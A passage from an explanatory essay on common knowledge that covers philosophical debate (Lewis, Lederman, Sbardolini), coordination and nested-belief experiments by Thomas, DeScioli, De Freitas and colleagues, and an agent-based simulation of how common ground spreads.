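This answer supports something like Lewis's basis better than it supports common knowledge. It explains why people would distinguish a public event from a private one, but not why they would need knowledge at every level. People may also recognise that an event is public by checking Lederman's observable cues, such as where the other person is looking.

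The philosopher Daniel Greco worries that if people lack common knowledge, we would have to reject the explanations in economics and linguistics that rely on it. Lederman replies that experiments have not confirmed the models behind these explanations well. Sbardolini would keep the models but treat them as describing ideally rational people, who are never ignorant of each other's minds and never disagree. On this view, ordinary people have only a few levels of mutual knowledge.

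Sbardolini denies that these ideal people are simplified versions of us in the way a frictionless plane is a simplified table. As friction decreases, a sliding object behaves more and more as it would without any. But in the electronic mail game, adding levels of mutual knowledge brings the players no closer to what they would do with common knowledge. Sbardolini therefore compares common knowledge to physicists' assumption that a teapot contains infinitely many molecules, which they use to explain why water suddenly turns to steam.

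The comparison is apt if we measure the distance from common knowledge by counting levels. But if we measure it by common p-belief, then as p approaches 1, behaviour in many games approaches what common knowledge would produce, so common knowledge may be an ordinary simplification in those games.

### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from a few levels of mutual knowledge in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, the participant was a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns. Buns are worth making only if the butcher makes hot dogs, and the butcher makes them only when the price is high enough.

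The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four ways in which participants learned the day's price.

| Condition | How the news arrived | What the baker knows about the butcher |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A messenger told only the baker | Nothing |
| Second level | The messenger told both, but the butcher does not know that the baker knows | The butcher knows the price |
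| Third level | The messenger also told the butcher that he would tell the baker, but not that the baker would hear about this | The butcher knows that the baker knows the price |
| Common | A public loudspeaker announced it | Both heard it, and both know that they did |

Only about 10% of the participants with private knowledge chose to make buns, compared with just under half in the second- and third-level conditions. Thomas and colleagues report that more people took the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than in any other condition. They conclude that people represent common knowledge as a distinct category, which makes them feel entitled to coordinate.

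If everyone were rational and this were common knowledge, the messenger would not have helped. In the second-level condition, the butcher does not know that the baker knows the price, so he has little reason to expect any buns. In the third-level condition, he believes that the baker has only private knowledge, so he should expect the baker to play safe and should do the same. A baker who follows this reasoning would not make buns in either case. The result fits models in which people think only a step or two ahead and stop at "the butcher knows that the price is high".

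The higher figure for the loudspeaker shows that publicity matters, but not how it matters. A loudspeaker announcement is also easier to understand than a message about who has told what to whom. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that in experiments of this kind a public event might directly prompt people to coordinate, as the moon does with corals, without their thinking about what others know.

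### Eighteen levels of belief

To test whether people make the inference from a public event to nested beliefs, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants what the characters in short stories were thinking. The first study used the answers of 60 people recruited online. In one story, a car crashes in front of a garden where Edward is working. There were three versions:

- *Asymmetrical:* Sally's roommate phones Sally to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it. Edward does not know about the call.
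- *Reciprocal:* The roommate then tells Edward about the call.
- *Public:* Edward and Sally are talking in the garden when the crash happens in front of them.

Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward had each of several thoughts. The simplest was that a car had crashed, and the others had two, four or six levels of nesting, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". In the public versions, the average ratings were 87.7 for the simplest thought and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for those with two, four and six levels. In the other versions, ratings were much lower for the nested thoughts that the scenario did not justify.

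The last question concerned a sentence with 18 levels, too many for anyone to be expected to follow, so participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that Edward and Sally had this knowledge no matter how many clauses were added, the second thought that they did not, and the third had no idea. In the public versions, 63.3% of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical versions.

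The second study tested 57 other people with cartoons, in case the difficulty lay in understanding the sentences. Two security guards in a library see a student spill coffee. In the private version, bookshelves hide the guards from each other. In another version, each secretly sees the other watching the spill, and in a third, each also discovers from security footage that the other saw them. In the public version, they stand in full view of each other. The 18-level attribution was endorsed by 89.5% of participants in the public version and 17.5% in the private one.

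Participants also credited the guards with knowledge they could not have. In the private version, average certainty ratings for the nested thoughts were between about 30 and 36, when they should have been at the bottom of the scale. This mistake is easy to make, and De Freitas and Pinker themselves assumed that asymmetrical information justifies two levels of nested belief until Huang noticed the error.

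None of these experiments detected common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues say they could not test for an infinite series of beliefs, and they use "knowledge" loosely enough to include credible belief. Their participants judged what characters in a story had reason to believe, which is close to Lewis's notion. Such judgements are compatible with Lederman's argument, since someone can think the characters have reason to hold 18 levels of belief even if the characters don't hold them.

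In one set of experiments, people were more willing to coordinate after a public announcement. In the other, they thought that a public event justified beliefs at any depth. Showing that people coordinate *because* they make this inference would take a further experiment.

### How common ground spreads

A fact can become public among people who are together, as in the loudspeaker and shared garden examples. But the speakers of a language, or the citizens of a country, never gather in one place. Clark used the term "common ground" for what such people can take for granted with each other. Following Lewis, he defined a fact as common ground when some state of affairs indicates to everyone both the fact and that everyone has information about that state of affairs. In practice, people may infer only a few levels of the hierarchy from that state of affairs, and Lederman suggests that two may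 be enough for conversation.

According to Clark, people add to their common ground when one person presents an idea and another accepts it. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice mentions a building wall with a picture on it, and Bob calls it "the street art near the station". Alice says "Yes" and continues, so they now both treat the picture as street art. She could instead have rejected the idea by calling the picture graffiti.

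Ye and colleagues simulate many such exchanges on a network. The agents choose between alternatives, such as rival slang words. For each word, every agent has a number from −1 to 1 that represents how certain it is that others know the word. At each step, a randomly chosen agent presents one word to a neighbour, who accepts or rejects it. The response may not reach the sender, who then interprets the silence as acceptance, rejection or something in between.

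The outcome depends on how often responses get lost and how senders interpret silence. When senders usually see the response, having more alternatives tends to split the population into clusters, each with its own common ground. When senders often see no response and take silence as rejection, the whole population reaches one common ground, however many alternatives there are. If they instead take silence as acceptance and there are many alternatives, common ground breaks down, and most agents end up with unrelated ideas of what the others know.

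Ye and colleagues think the model could explain why common ground is more fragile online, where people often get no reply to what they post. Their results come from simulations, which do not yet show that real online communities behave this way. The agents also estimate only what others know and have no beliefs about each other's estimates, so even when the whole population agrees, we cannot tell from the model whether anyone knows that everyone agrees.
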